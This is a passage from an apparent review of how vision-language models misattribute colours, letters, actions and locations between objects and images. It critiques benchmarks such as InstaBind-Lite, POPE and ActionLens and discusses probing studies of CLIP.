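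| Task | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Ultra 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all features | 85 → 100 | 97 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Name one feature | 95 → 98 | 86 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 83 |
| Compare two objects | 80 → 91 | 88 → 98 | 92 → 99 | 84 → 89 |
| Solve the analogy | 91 → 99 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 56 → 60 |

GPT-4V's improvement in listing features, from 85% with only six simple shapes in one image to 100% when it saw the pairs separately, is the result most relevant to binding. But separate images also make it clear which pair is which, and may show the shapes in more detail.

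The results for Gemini Ultra 1.5 do not fit the binding explanation well. It listed every feature correctly but solved only 56% of the analogies, where guessing would give 50%. Using separate images hardly helped. Its problem with analogies must have come after it had read the shapes. When asked for a single feature, such as the colour of the left object in a given pair, it was right only 81% of the time. Since it could list the whole scene, it had evidently matched the features to the right objects, so it may have failed to work out which object the question meant.

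Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, found similar mix-ups in Raven's matrices, a common type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes, eight containing a pattern, and the task is to choose the pattern for the empty box. The five models they tested did little or no better than guessing on most puzzles. GPT-4V's descriptions of the boxes sometimes combined parts of several patterns, which they call "Chimera descriptions". In one puzzle, it described a triangle with an X inside, apparently taking one of the parts from the neighbouring box.

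That example is not clear evidence of a visual mix-up, because GPT-4V could have copied the X from its own text. It described the boxes in order, and it had just described the two boxes to the left as a square with an X inside and a circle with an X inside. Zhang, Bai and colleagues list such copying as a separate kind of error, in which one mistake carries over into later descriptions. A feature taken from a box that the model had not yet described would be better evidence.

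Showing the patterns separately helped here too. On 60 computer-generated puzzles, GPT-4V was right 21.2% of the time when it received each pattern as a separate image along with the whole puzzle, and 7.4% when it saw only the whole puzzle. Guessing would give about 12%. These rates amount to roughly 13 and 4 correct answers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. On a researcher-made puzzle of medium difficulty, correct written descriptions of the patterns raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 20% to 80% over ten attempts. This also suggests that reading the patterns was a large part of the problem.

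None of the five models used words such as "likely" or "maybe" in their answers. GPT-4V often gave different answers to the same puzzle when asked again, but worded each one as certain. The models' false answers were therefore confident in their wording, whatever probabilities the models assigned to them.

### Letters beside the circled one

*Vision language models are blind* describes models that see most things well but struggle when shapes are very close together. Its seven tasks include counting the crossings of two lines, judging whether two circles overlap and following coloured paths on a simple subway map. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 77.84%.

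In the task most relevant to binding, the models had to say which letter of a word had a red circle around it. They could spell the whole word correctly with the circle drawn on it, so they recognised the letters. But they identified the circled letter only 79% of the time, and their wrong answers were often a letter next to it. Naming the adjacent letter is one of the clearest binding errors in these tests, because it gives that letter its neighbour's location. Sometimes the models named a character that was not in the word, which is an unsupported answer.

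Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then put spaces between the letters. With three spaces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95% accuracy, and it named a neighbouring letter in only 12 of its 40 remaining errors. In the others, it mostly took the circle for part of the letter or read a "q" as a "g". The effect of distance supports the idea that models read features from slightly wrong locations, and is harder to explain if models can combine features from anywhere in the picture. It also resembles crowding in human vision.

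Extra reasoning did not help the models of the time with these tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking scored 71.59%, and the ordinary version scored 72.75%. The thinking version's written reasoning repeated the same misreadings. Wick's later result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was different, perhaps because reasoning helps a model go through a list of separate letters but cannot add detail that the model never picked up.

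### What newer models still get wrong

Models that search for coloured letters almost perfectly still fail some other tests. Wick showed Claude Opus 4.8 pictures with only vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted. The model wrongly said yes for 49 of 100 pictures, while GPT-5.5 made no errors. No bar was tilted, so the model cannot have taken the tilt from another object, and binding does not explain its errors.

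Large diagrams also still cause reading errors. Liu found that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones in a single reading of grids of up to 10 by 10 points. Reading the same image twice and checking the differences gave a perfect transcription for 57 of 96 grids. Using a rotated copy for the second reading raised this to 86. The model missed the same lines each time it read the same view, so repeating a question is a poor check on this kind of error.

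*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) produced the lowest scores. It has 85 questions in 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops and putting line crossings in order. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 still got 2 of the 85 questions right. Many of the tasks require following a line or comparing shapes piece by piece. The results show that even strong models can fail badly on drawings, but they do not measure how often a model gives one object another object's colour.

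The scene description task would be more informative on that question than any of the newer tests, if researchers scored recombined features separately. Wick asked the newest models only whether a target was present or how many targets there were, in pictures of at most 32 items, and Jia and colleagues asked only for counts. A model that can find one red T may still mix up colours when it has to describe a dozen objects.

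## Tests with photographs of similar objects

Photographs are closer than drawings to the images people ask models about. But the two best-known tests of false statements about photographs check only whether objects are present, so they miss binding errors.

### What presence tests leave out

The older test, CHAIR, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It scores a model's description of a photograph with a fraction:

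CHAIR = (objects mentioned that are absent) / (all objects mentioned)

The table in the first section has a red cup, a blue bowl and a green plate on it. The description "a blue cup, a red bowl and a green plate" contains two binding errors but gets a perfect score of 0 out of 3. "A red cup, a blue bowl, a green plate and a spoon" gets every colour right but scores worse, at 1 out of 4, because it adds a spoon that isn't there.

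The other test is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has 500 photographs with six questions each, half about objects that are in the photograph and half about objects that aren't. The questions are only about whether an object is present, so a model that wrongly identifies the bowl as red can still answer correctly that there is a bowl.

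POPE scores also leave little room to distinguish good models. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the test's labels and found that 9.3% of the objects listed as present were not there and another 13.8% were debatable. Many models were already right more than 90% of the time about both present and absent objects. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still used CHAIR, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) still used POPE. A newer test, *DO-Bench* (2026), is meant to separate failures of perception from the influence of language priors, but its questions are also about whether an object exists.

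Broader studies of errors can have the same gap. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images and concluded that recent models have almost eliminated most types of error. Their types are missed objects, misrecognised objects, invented objects, relevant objects left out of the description, and reliance on different parts of the image than people use, none of which covers a swapped colour. They also asked for a one-sentence guess at what was happening in the scene, which rarely requires mentioning the colour of a bowl.

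### False features from the same photograph

Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, extended POPE to colours, materials and shapes. In one version, the false features came from other objects in the same photograph. If a photograph showed a road sign and a green tree, the question could be whether the road sign was green. Pham and Schott report that the three models they tested did worst in this version, and conclude that models are likely to assign features to the wrong objects.

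Their results support this conclusion for only one of the three models, InstructBLIP. The right answer was "yes" for about half of the questions about features, so each model's published accuracy and proportion of "yes" answers can be used to estimate roughly how often it accepted a false feature. InstructBLIP accepted about 15% of false features chosen at random and 25% of those belonging to another object in the picture. LLaVA accepted about a third in both cases, and mPLUG-Owl slightly more than a third. If a model accepts a false colour equally often whether or not the colour is in the picture, it probably just tends to answer "yes".

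Even InstructBLIP's increase may not be entirely due to binding errors. The model also accepted about 21% of the false features that Pham and Schott chose because they often occur with the true ones in the dataset. Yes-or-no questions are also limited because a wrong "yes" doesn't show which colour the model would have named unprompted.

### How InstaBind-Lite traces a wrong colour

Xu and colleagues designed InstaBind-Lite so that they could trace a wrong answer to a particular object. They collected 524 photographs, mostly from the web and from COCO, a standard research collection. The photographs contain 529 groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people, with 1,773 objects in total. For each object, the researchers recorded its colour and its place in the row. For people, they used the colour of the clothes on the upper body. They then generated 9,580 questions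 of four types:

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Position to colour | "What color is the leftmost car?" | 1,773 |
| Colour to position | "Where is the red car?" | 1,773 |
| Relation | "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" | 2,488 |
| Yes or no | "Is the middle car red?" | 3,546 |

The tests produce three figures: misbindings as a share of all questions (the misbinding rate), misbindings as a share of wrong answers, and the share of misbindings that came from an object next to the target. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If 10 of those answers give another object's colour or position, and 8 of those 10 take it from an object next to the target, the figures are 10%, 50% and 80%.

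The table gives the results in per cent for five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and for two commercial models. An out-of-set answer matches no object in the group.

| Model | Correct | Misbinding rate | Out-of-set | Misbindings among wrong answers | From a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.37 | 34.01 | 7.89 | 74.54 | 78.70 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.18 | 18.96 | 7.13 | 65.77 | 80.51 |
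| LLaVA-OneVision | 72.30 | 18.58 | 6.88 | 67.07 | 76.97 |
| InternVL3 | 76.69 | 14.01 | 7.36 | 60.10 | 84.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.89 | 13.65 | 7.07 | 56.62 | 82.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (commercial) | 81.52 | 9.31 | 7.53 | 50.40 | 84.64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (commercial) | 80.13 | 5.79 | 9.66 | 29.15 | 78.38 |

The differences between models are too large to be an accident of which photographs the researchers chose. When they repeatedly resampled the photographs, the 95% interval for LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate was 32.70% to 35.24%, and for Gemini's 5.02% to 6.53%. Scoring errors are also unlikely to explain the differences, at least for the open models. Human checkers agreed with the scoring program on all 200 answers they reviewed, though none of those came from the commercial models.

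Better models differ from worse ones mainly in how often they misbind. Qwen3-VL-Plus was right 27 percentage points more often than LLaVA-1.5, and its misbinding rate was 25 points lower. The out-of-set rate hardly varied and was highest for Gemini, the model with the fewest misbindings. Gemini's out-of-set rate was 9.66% and its misbinding rate was 5.79%, so binding errors are not the main reason it gets these questions wrong. The other six models misbound more often than they gave out-of-set answers.

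Some of the misbindings are probably guesses, especially in answers to "Where is the red car?" Every other place in the row belongs to another car, so any wrong place a model names at random counts as a misbinding. The definition is also hard to apply to yes-or-no questions, because the answer contains neither a colour nor a place. A wrong "yes" to "Is the middle car red?" can be matched to another car if that car is red, but a wrong "no" can't be matched to any car.

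### How much neighbours matter

Xu and colleagues report that about 81% of the misbindings came from an object right next to the target. They take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete in the model and that the errors are not random guesses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the groups are so small that a random choice would often land on a neighbour too.

In a row of three, the middle object has only neighbours, and each end object has one neighbour and one object further away. More generally, a row of *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1) ways to pick a target and a different object as the source of the wrong answer. In 2(*n* − 1) of these, the two are next to each other, so the chance of a neighbour is

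2(*n* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1) = 2/*n*

| Objects in the group | Number of groups | Neighbour share by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 391 | 67% |
| 4 | 98 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 40% |
| 6 | 8 | 33% |

Averaged over all 1,773 objects, the chance level is about 60%. The number to explain is therefore the difference of about 21 points.

Relation questions account for some of that difference. A model asked "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" may answer "red" only because the word is in the question. That answer still counts as a neighbour's colour, because the red car is always next to the target. Relation questions also ask about middle objects more often than the other types do, which raises their chance level to about 66%.

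The published totals limit how much repetition can explain. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, the questions that ask for a colour (position to colour, and relation) produced about 42% of all misbindings. Even if all of those came from a neighbour, and the rest did so at the chance rate of 60%, the overall share from neighbours would be 77%, below the observed 85%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 82%, above the observed 78%, so repetition could in principle explain its whole excess over chance.

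This limit depends on how the researchers chose the false colours for the yes-or-no questions. If they mostly used the colours of neighbouring objects, most wrong "yes" answers would count as neighbour errors because of that choice, and even the result for Qwen3-VL-Plus would be doubtful.

Some of these models probably have a bias towards neighbouring objects, but it is much weaker than it appears from the 81% figure. A cleaner test would use only questions about the colour of an end object in a row of three. The two possible sources would then be one neighbour and one more distant object, so chance would be exactly 50%.

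A real preference for neighbouring objects would fit the idea that models read features from slightly wrong locations, as they seemed to do when they named the letter beside the circled one. It could also come from counting errors, since a model that miscounts when locating the third car from the left will usually pick the second or fourth. For this analysis, Xu and colleagues recorded the order of the objects but not the distances between them. Neighbouring cars can be far apart, so the results don't show whether physical closeness matters.

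### Cropping out the neighbours

If neighbouring objects cause the errors, removing those objects should reduce the errors. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour. They made two crops of each photograph, a tight one with a margin of 15% of the target's width and height, and a wider one with a margin of 50%. Expressions such as "third from the left" make no sense in a crop, so they asked instead for the colour of the object shown in the tight crop and of the object closest to the centre in the wider one.

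| Model | Correct, full photo → tight crop | Misbinding rate, full photo → tight crop | Misbinding rate, wider crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.92 → 68.06 | 34.33 → 15.21 | 18.21 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.22 → 71.44 | 21.76 → 11.19 | 11.92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.98 → 69.56 | 20.56 → 15.61 | 15.84 |
| InternVL3 | 69.87 → 66.70 | 13.59 → 13.42 | 12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.56 → 69.44 | 14.57 → 12.72 | 11.24 |
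| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.23 → 71.84 | 8.89 → 10.02 | 11.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.46 → 71.53 | 7.16 → 8.97 | 9.18 |

The tight crop cut LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate by more than half and MiniCPM's by about half. LLaVA-OneVision improved less. The change for InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL was too small to distinguish from no effect, although the wider crop helped Qwen2.5-VL. Neither commercial model improved, and Gemini's rate went up slightly.

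LLaVA-1.5's improvement with cropping is good evidence that it had trouble selecting the right object. It isn't clear that the neighbours' colours were the problem, because cropping also removed the need to work out which object was third from the left. To separate these two explanations, researchers could draw a box around the target in the full photograph, or keep the original question and paint the neighbours grey.

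The tight crops removed the neighbouring objects, apart from fragments where objects overlapped, yet the misbinding rate was still between 9% and 16%. Since a model can't take a colour from a car that isn't in the image, many of these answers must have matched a neighbour by coincidence, perhaps because a few colours, such as black and white, are very common.

The cropped photographs can therefore serve as a control. If coincidences are equally common in the full photographs, about 19 of LLaVA-1.5's 34 percentage points are due to the presence of other objects, and none of Gemini's 7 are. This estimate is rough because cropping also removes useful context and may cause new mistakes, in which case coincidences would be less common in the full photographs than in the cropped ones.

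Comparing Gemini with blind guessing gives a similar result. Each object in InstaBind-Lite has a colour unique within its group, and the groups in the colour questions contain about 2.5 other objects on average. If a model guessed blindly among the eleven basic colour words, about a quarter of its wrong guesses would match the colour of one of those other objects. On the colour questions, 25% of Gemini's wrong answers matched in this way, compared with 66% of LLaVA-1.5's. Gemini presumably doesn't guess blindly, and some of its errors may well be real swaps, but the number of matches alone is not evidence of swaps.

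All seven models got between 67% and 72% of the tightly cropped questions right, although their scores on the full photographs ranged from 48% to 74%. A model that reads charts and documents should not have much trouble naming the colour of a single object that fills the picture. The similar scores suggest that the models share some other difficulty, such as bad lighting, or that they distinguish grey from silver differently than the researchers do. Xu and colleagues tried to exclude uncertain colours, but their check of the scoring program would not necessarily have revealed this kind of difference. Such a difference would also help explain why weak and strong models have such similar out-of-set rates.

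Xu and colleagues also show six photographs of bags, basins, bottles, cars, cups and umbrellas. In each case, a model gave a neighbouring object's colour when shown the full picture but the right colour for both crops. These are convincing examples of binding errors, but the researchers picked them by hand. Five of the six came from InternVL3, whose misbinding rate hardly changed with cropping, so cropping must have introduced about as many errors in that model as it fixed.

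### Listing the objects first

In another trial, Xu and colleagues kept the full photographs and had the five open models list every object in the group from left to right, with its colour, before answering. This resembles the strategy of processing objects one at a time.

| Model | Change in correct answers (points) | Misbinding rate, direct → list first |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | +1.54 | 14.01 → 9.65 |
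| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | +2.17 | 18.96 → 15.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −2.69 | 13.65 → 12.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.64 | 18.58 → 19.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −22.58 | 34.01 → 35.16 |

Listing helped two models and made the other three less accurate. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the five, fell from 54% to 32% correct while its misbinding rate barely changed, so it seems to have failed to follow the longer instructions.

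With the list, InternVL3's misbinding rate fell by 4.36 points, but its accuracy rose by only 1.54 points, so on balance other wrong answers replaced most of the misbindings that disappeared. The list still helped InternVL3 somewhat, while the tight crop did not, possibly because the model has trouble matching a phrase like "second from the left" to an object, which a written list makes easier. This explanation is speculative because the list trial used all 9,580 questions, while the cropping trial used only those about colour.

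### Other tests that look for the source of an error

Few other recent tests record where a wrong feature came from, and none of those below reports a figure equivalent to the misbinding rate.

*Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) covers only the task of finding the object that a description refers to, such as a particular chair or door. When the scene contained several objects of the same class, the system chose the wrong one for 45.6% of the descriptions. The figure was 1.4% when there was only one object of the class, but a low rate is expected when there is no other object of that class to choose. The 45.6% is more useful because it suggests that selecting among similar objects can be a large problem even before any question of colour arises.

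Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, traced the features mentioned in the written reasoning of four open models. They took photographs with one main object, used an image generator to add up to four others, and asked the models what kind of thing the main object was. When there were more added objects, the models mentioned about as many features in total, but a larger share of those features belonged to the added objects, and accuracy fell as that share rose.

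This is only a partial parallel to misbinding, because a model that mentions the bars of a cage has not necessarily attributed them to the bird. The kind of added object also mattered in a way that binding does not predict. Adding a bird cage to a picture of a bird did little or no harm, but adding objects associated with a different class, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, did the most harm. The models may have inferred the main object from its surroundings.

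The tests most similar to InstaBind-Lite evaluate longer descriptions. *Describe Anything* (2025) introduced DLC-Bench, in which a model describes one marked region of a picture and a language model then checks the description against a list of questions. Some of the questions cover details that should not appear in the description. These include features that such objects often have but this one lacks, which would be unsupported answers, and details from elsewhere in the picture, which could be binding errors. DLC-Bench counts both towards a single score.

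*PerceptionDLM* (2026) extends this to several marked objects in the same picture. Its test, ParaDLC-Bench, has 2,345 questions and penalises a description that includes features of another marked object. On the questions about details that should not appear in the description, GPT-5.2 scored 71.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.1%.

The missing 29% and 19% are not misbinding rates, because they combine leaked features with invented ones and because a model gets no credit for leaving out a false detail if it fails to recognise the object. The scores also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o scored 79.6% on the corresponding questions of the original DLC-Bench, while GPT-5.2, a much newer model, later scored 60.8%. The questions about leaked features already exist, so scoring them separately would estimate how often these stronger models misbind when they describe several objects in a photograph.

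## Mix-ups across images, scans, charts and tables

People often give a model several pictures at once, such as product photographs to compare or the images from one scan. The model can attribute something in one picture to another, for example by reporting that the red cup from the first photograph is in the second. Which picture an object appears in is part of its location, so this is a binding error. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, call this cross-image information leakage.

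### How several images share one sequence

When a typical model receives several images, it joins their tokens and the text into one sequence. In a test in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), six small images became 144 tokens each, so the backbone received 864 image tokens. Models mark the boundaries between images with extra tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* that Qwen2.5-VL has special tokens for the start and end of an image, InternVL3 uses a pair of tags, and LLaVA-OneVision uses only a line break.

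These markers don't stop information from crossing between images. Each token in the backbone can draw on every token before it, so the third image's tokens can take in information from the first two images, but not the other way round. A question that follows the images can draw on all of them. The model can therefore assign a colour to the wrong image in two ways. The colour can mix into another image's tokens while the backbone processes the sequence, or it can stay in the right tokens and the model can mistakenly read it from there when answering about another image.

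Lee and colleagues found that image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B attend strongly to the marker of their own image. This adds much the same vector to every token in that image, which works like a shared label. Some attention still crossed between images. When the researchers removed the markers, accuracy on Mantis-Eval, a set of multi-image questions, fell from 59.91% to 53.46%. Replacing the markers with other special tokens hardly helped (53.92%), so the model seems to depend on the particular markers it learned in training.

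The researchers also strengthened the markers by multiplying the markers' vectors by a constant. Attention from the third image to the first two then fell by about half, and accuracy rose to 63.13%. This is some evidence that attention between images causes errors. But in models with at least 7 billion parameters, the gain on this test was under two points, and the scores don't show how many of the corrected answers had been mix-ups.

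### Captions that merge two pictures

Park and colleagues designed a test whose wrong answers are more informative. They used 500 pairs of pictures and gave the model three captions for one picture in each pair: the correct one, the other picture's caption, and one that merged the two. If one picture shows yellow tulips and the other red roses, the merged caption is "yellow tulips and red roses".

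Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption when it received only the relevant picture. When it received both pictures, its probabilities for all three captions centred near chance. In one example, it chose "yellow tulips and blue irises", and when the researchers replaced the irises with sunflowers, it chose the caption with tulips and sunflowers. The error changed with the other picture, so a language prior can't easily explain it, although this is a single example.

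Larger models had the problem too. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 85.30% of the time with one picture and 76.66% with both. It chose the merged caption less often with both pictures than with one, and since there were only three captions, it must have chosen the other picture's caption more often. It may have confused which picture the question was about rather than blended the two. Choosing the merged caption is also an ambiguous sign of leakage, because that caption correctly describes the pair as a whole, and a model that overlooked the instruction to describe only one picture would choose it too.

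Park and colleagues also measured how similar the average vectors of different images were. In Qwen3-VL-8B, similarity rose from 0.340 to 0.366 when the model processed the images together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it hardly changed (0.336 and 0.335), yet this model did choose merged captions more often. Its errors may have arisen only when it read the image tokens. This evidence is weak, though, because an average over a whole image could easily hide the movement of one colour.

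### The number and order of images

Broader tests with several images show large drops in accuracy but tell us less about the cause. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models with 3,484 questions. When they asked which image contained a combination of object and attribute, such as a red car, average accuracy was 26.7%. They conclude that models often recognise that the combination is present but can't tell which image it is in. That would be a misplacement, but they did not label individual wrong answers this way, and most of the models were small.

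More images also made the task harder for the two strongest models in the test, both now more than a year old:

| Model | Attribute questions, easy → more images | Position questions, easy → more images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.8% → 45.8% | 88.5% → 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% → 47.5% | 80.8% → 37.6% |

Such a drop need not come from mix-ups. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) asked older open models to count objects and added increasing numbers of irrelevant images. When the objects were all in one image, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 66.5% as the number of irrelevant images rose from 1 to 34. When the objects were spread over two images, it fell from 75.0% to 12.5%. The irrelevant images contained none of the objects being counted, so the model can't have miscounted by including real ones from the wrong image.

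The length of the sequence seems to matter more than the number of images. When Das and colleagues averaged neighbouring image tokens to make the sequence four to eight times shorter, all the models improved. Removing detail from the pictures without shortening the sequence did not have this effect.

*MIHBench*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), contains 4,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 2,400 ask whether an object is in all three of a set of pictures. If models attributed objects in one picture to another, they should often say "yes" when one picture lacks the object. The published scores for four open models imply that they did this on only 4% to 11% of the questions whose answer was "no", but wrongly said "no" on 37% to 68% of those whose answer was "yes". Most of the errors that the benchmark counts as hallucinations in this task are therefore missed objects.

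The pattern reverses when the question is whether four pictures show the same object. In the negative cases, three pictures show one object from different angles and the fourth shows something from another category. By the same calculation, the models wrongly answered "yes" to between 43% and 95% of these. Leakage from the three matching pictures could explain this, but so could a general tendency to answer "yes". LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the model with the 95% rate, answered "yes" to 97% of all questions in this task.

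The position of the odd picture also mattered. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this only with a model called Mantis, which missed the odd picture more often when it came later in the sequence. This could be because information flows one way, so a later picture's tokens can take in content from the matching pictures before it, or because the model attends less to later pictures. Order affects stronger models too. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o changed both its answer and its explanation after the researchers rearranged the images.

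### When separate images help

In the analogy test by Campbell and colleagues, GPT-4V listed features better when the same six shapes were split across three images instead of shown in one. The tests above added new content, which may explain why their results differ. Separate images can work well if they are simple. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, each of the six images contained one shape and one letter, and the model listed the letters in the right order 97.0% of the time.

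Researchers can go further by having the model process each image separately, so that information can't leak between images. For questions such as whether any of the images contains a zebra, Min and colleagues asked about one image at a time and combined the answers. Every model they compared did better this way than when it saw all the images together.

Park and colleagues got the opposite result on MIRB, a benchmark with more varied questions, many of which require comparing images. They had each model respond to each image separately, then answer the question from those written responses, given in order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 50.53% to 38.18%, and the other five models also got worse. The written responses probably left out details that the comparison needed.

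Separating images inside the model has similar limits. Das and colleagues trained a small version of LLaVA-OneVision with attention between images blocked in some or all of its layers, then tested whether it could find the object that appeared in only a minority of the images. It was right 50.9% of the time when attention was blocked in the later half of the layers, 28.8% when it was blocked in the earlier half, and 20.9% when it was blocked in all of them. The early layers apparently need to exchange information between images for this task.

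### Actions given to the wrong person

The applied evidence comes from benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often these models misplace a finding when people use them at work. The most direct measurements are for video. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five-second film clips with a red box around one person and a blue box around another. The question was what the person in the blue box was doing, and one of the three wrong options was always the action of the person in the red box.

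On a set of 250 of these questions, people answered 92.4% correctly, GPT-5.2 76.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 54.4%. Faure and colleagues also tested 16 open models on the full set of 2,000 questions and report what share of each model's wrong answers named the other person's action. Multiplying that share by the model's overall error rate gives a figure comparable to the misbinding rate. The table shows six of these models, in per cent.

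| Model | Correct | Other person's action, among wrong answers | Other person's action, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 34.0 | 51.9 | 34 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.7 | 53.4 | 26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.0 | 42.7 | 16 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.5 | 43.1 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7 | 45.0 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4 | 28.1 | 12 |

If the models chose at random among the three wrong options, the middle column would show 33.3%, and 13 of the 16 models were above that. The excess is moderate for the better models. Qwen3.5-27B chose the other person's action in 45.0% of its errors and each of the other two wrong options in 27.5% on average. That 17.5-point difference corresponds to about 6% of all questions.

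Even this excess may not be entirely due to binding errors, because the options were not equally plausible. Without the video, InternVL3.5-38B chose the right answer 43.3% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%. Models may also have picked some wrong options because they seemed more plausible than others. The same models' wrong answers without the video would be a better baseline than 33.3%.

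Part of the difficulty was finding the right person. When Faure and colleagues replaced the boxes with descriptions such as "second person from the left", all five models they tested scored 1.15 to 6.50 points lower. Mixing up information between video frames does not seem to explain the errors in general, because InternVL3.5-8B did about as well on these questions with one frame as with many, and Qwen3.5-4B did much better with eight frames than with one.

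### Left and right in scans

A medical scan is often a series of images, and their order could affect where a model places a finding. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested this by rearranging the images, for example in reverse order, without mirroring any of them. GPT-5.4 switched its answer about which side of the brain the lesion was on in up to 20.5% of cases with T2 images, a common type of MRI.

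This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but it also sets a minimum error rate. "Left" and "right" can't both be correct for the same lesion, so at least one answer in each flipped pair was wrong. Where 20.5% of cases flipped, GPT-5.4 must have given the wrong side in at least 10% of its answers, averaged over the two orders.

A misunderstanding of how scans display left and right would not explain the flips, because it should produce the same wrong side in both orders. The flips may not be binding errors either. GPT-5.4 may have guessed the side, and there may have been no second lesion whose location it could have confused with the first.

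### Series in charts and values in tables

In a chart with several lines, the legend links each colour to a name. A model that gets these links wrong can read a whole line of values correctly but assign them to the wrong series. *LegendBench* (2026) points out that this mistake can carry over to all later reasoning about the chart. *ChartMind* (2025) has an error category for wrong links between chart elements and legend colours, but the category also includes confusion where coloured areas overlap, so it doesn't isolate binding errors.

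Correct answers about charts can be misleading too. A model might match the first name in the legend to the highest line and be right by luck. *LegendBench* tests for this by generating versions of a chart that differ only in the legend. If swapping the colours of two names in the legend should change the answer but the model's answer stays the same, the model probably did not use the legend.

An overall score on table questions doesn't show where a wrong value came from. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on questions that involve several tables. It was right 37.50% of the time, and 38.14% with stronger markers between the tables. Mix-ups between tables may have been rare, or the markers may have done little to prevent them. To find out which, researchers would need to check whether each wrong value appears in another table, or in another row or column of the same one,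 and how often such matches would occur by chance.

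## What probes find about binding inside the model

A model that gives a wrong answer about a red cup and a blue bowl may have lost the pairing of colours and objects, or kept it but failed to use it. Probes help researchers tell which happened because they use the model's internal vectors rather than its answer. Researchers run many labelled pictures through the model with its weights fixed, save the vectors from one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the bowl's colour from them. They then score the classifier on new pictures.

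A high score means that this classifier can recover the colour from the vectors. A low score is harder to interpret, because another classifier might do better on the same vectors. High scores also need a comparison, since a classifier can memorise its training examples. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) recommends control tasks, in which the same classifier has to learn arbitrary labels.

The same paper warns that a fall in probe accuracy from one layer to the next does not measure lost information. Huang and colleagues proved that no layer can add binding information that was missing from the layer before it. Yet probe accuracy often rises through a model, as Ogata and Nakashima found in Gemma 4 12B, so the layers must have made existing information easier to read. A fall can likewise mean that the information has only changed format.

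### CLIP and the swapped caption

Much of the early evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for captions. Each outputs a single vector, and training makes an image's vector more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. CLIP does not write text, but many vision-language models use its image encoder.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP could match pictures to their correct captions rather than to rearranged versions of them. CLIP often failed, as if it ignored word order. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), Lewis and colleagues also found poor binding in scenes with two objects. Their test included new combinations of familiar features, so it measured generalisation as well as binding.

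Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the caption test on three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLIP had to choose between captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". It was right 50% to 58% of the time, close to chance. They also trained linear probes to read a given object's colour or texture from the image vector alone. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time, even for combinations absent from the training pictures. The image vector therefore contained the pairing, but CLIP's comparison with the caption did not use it.

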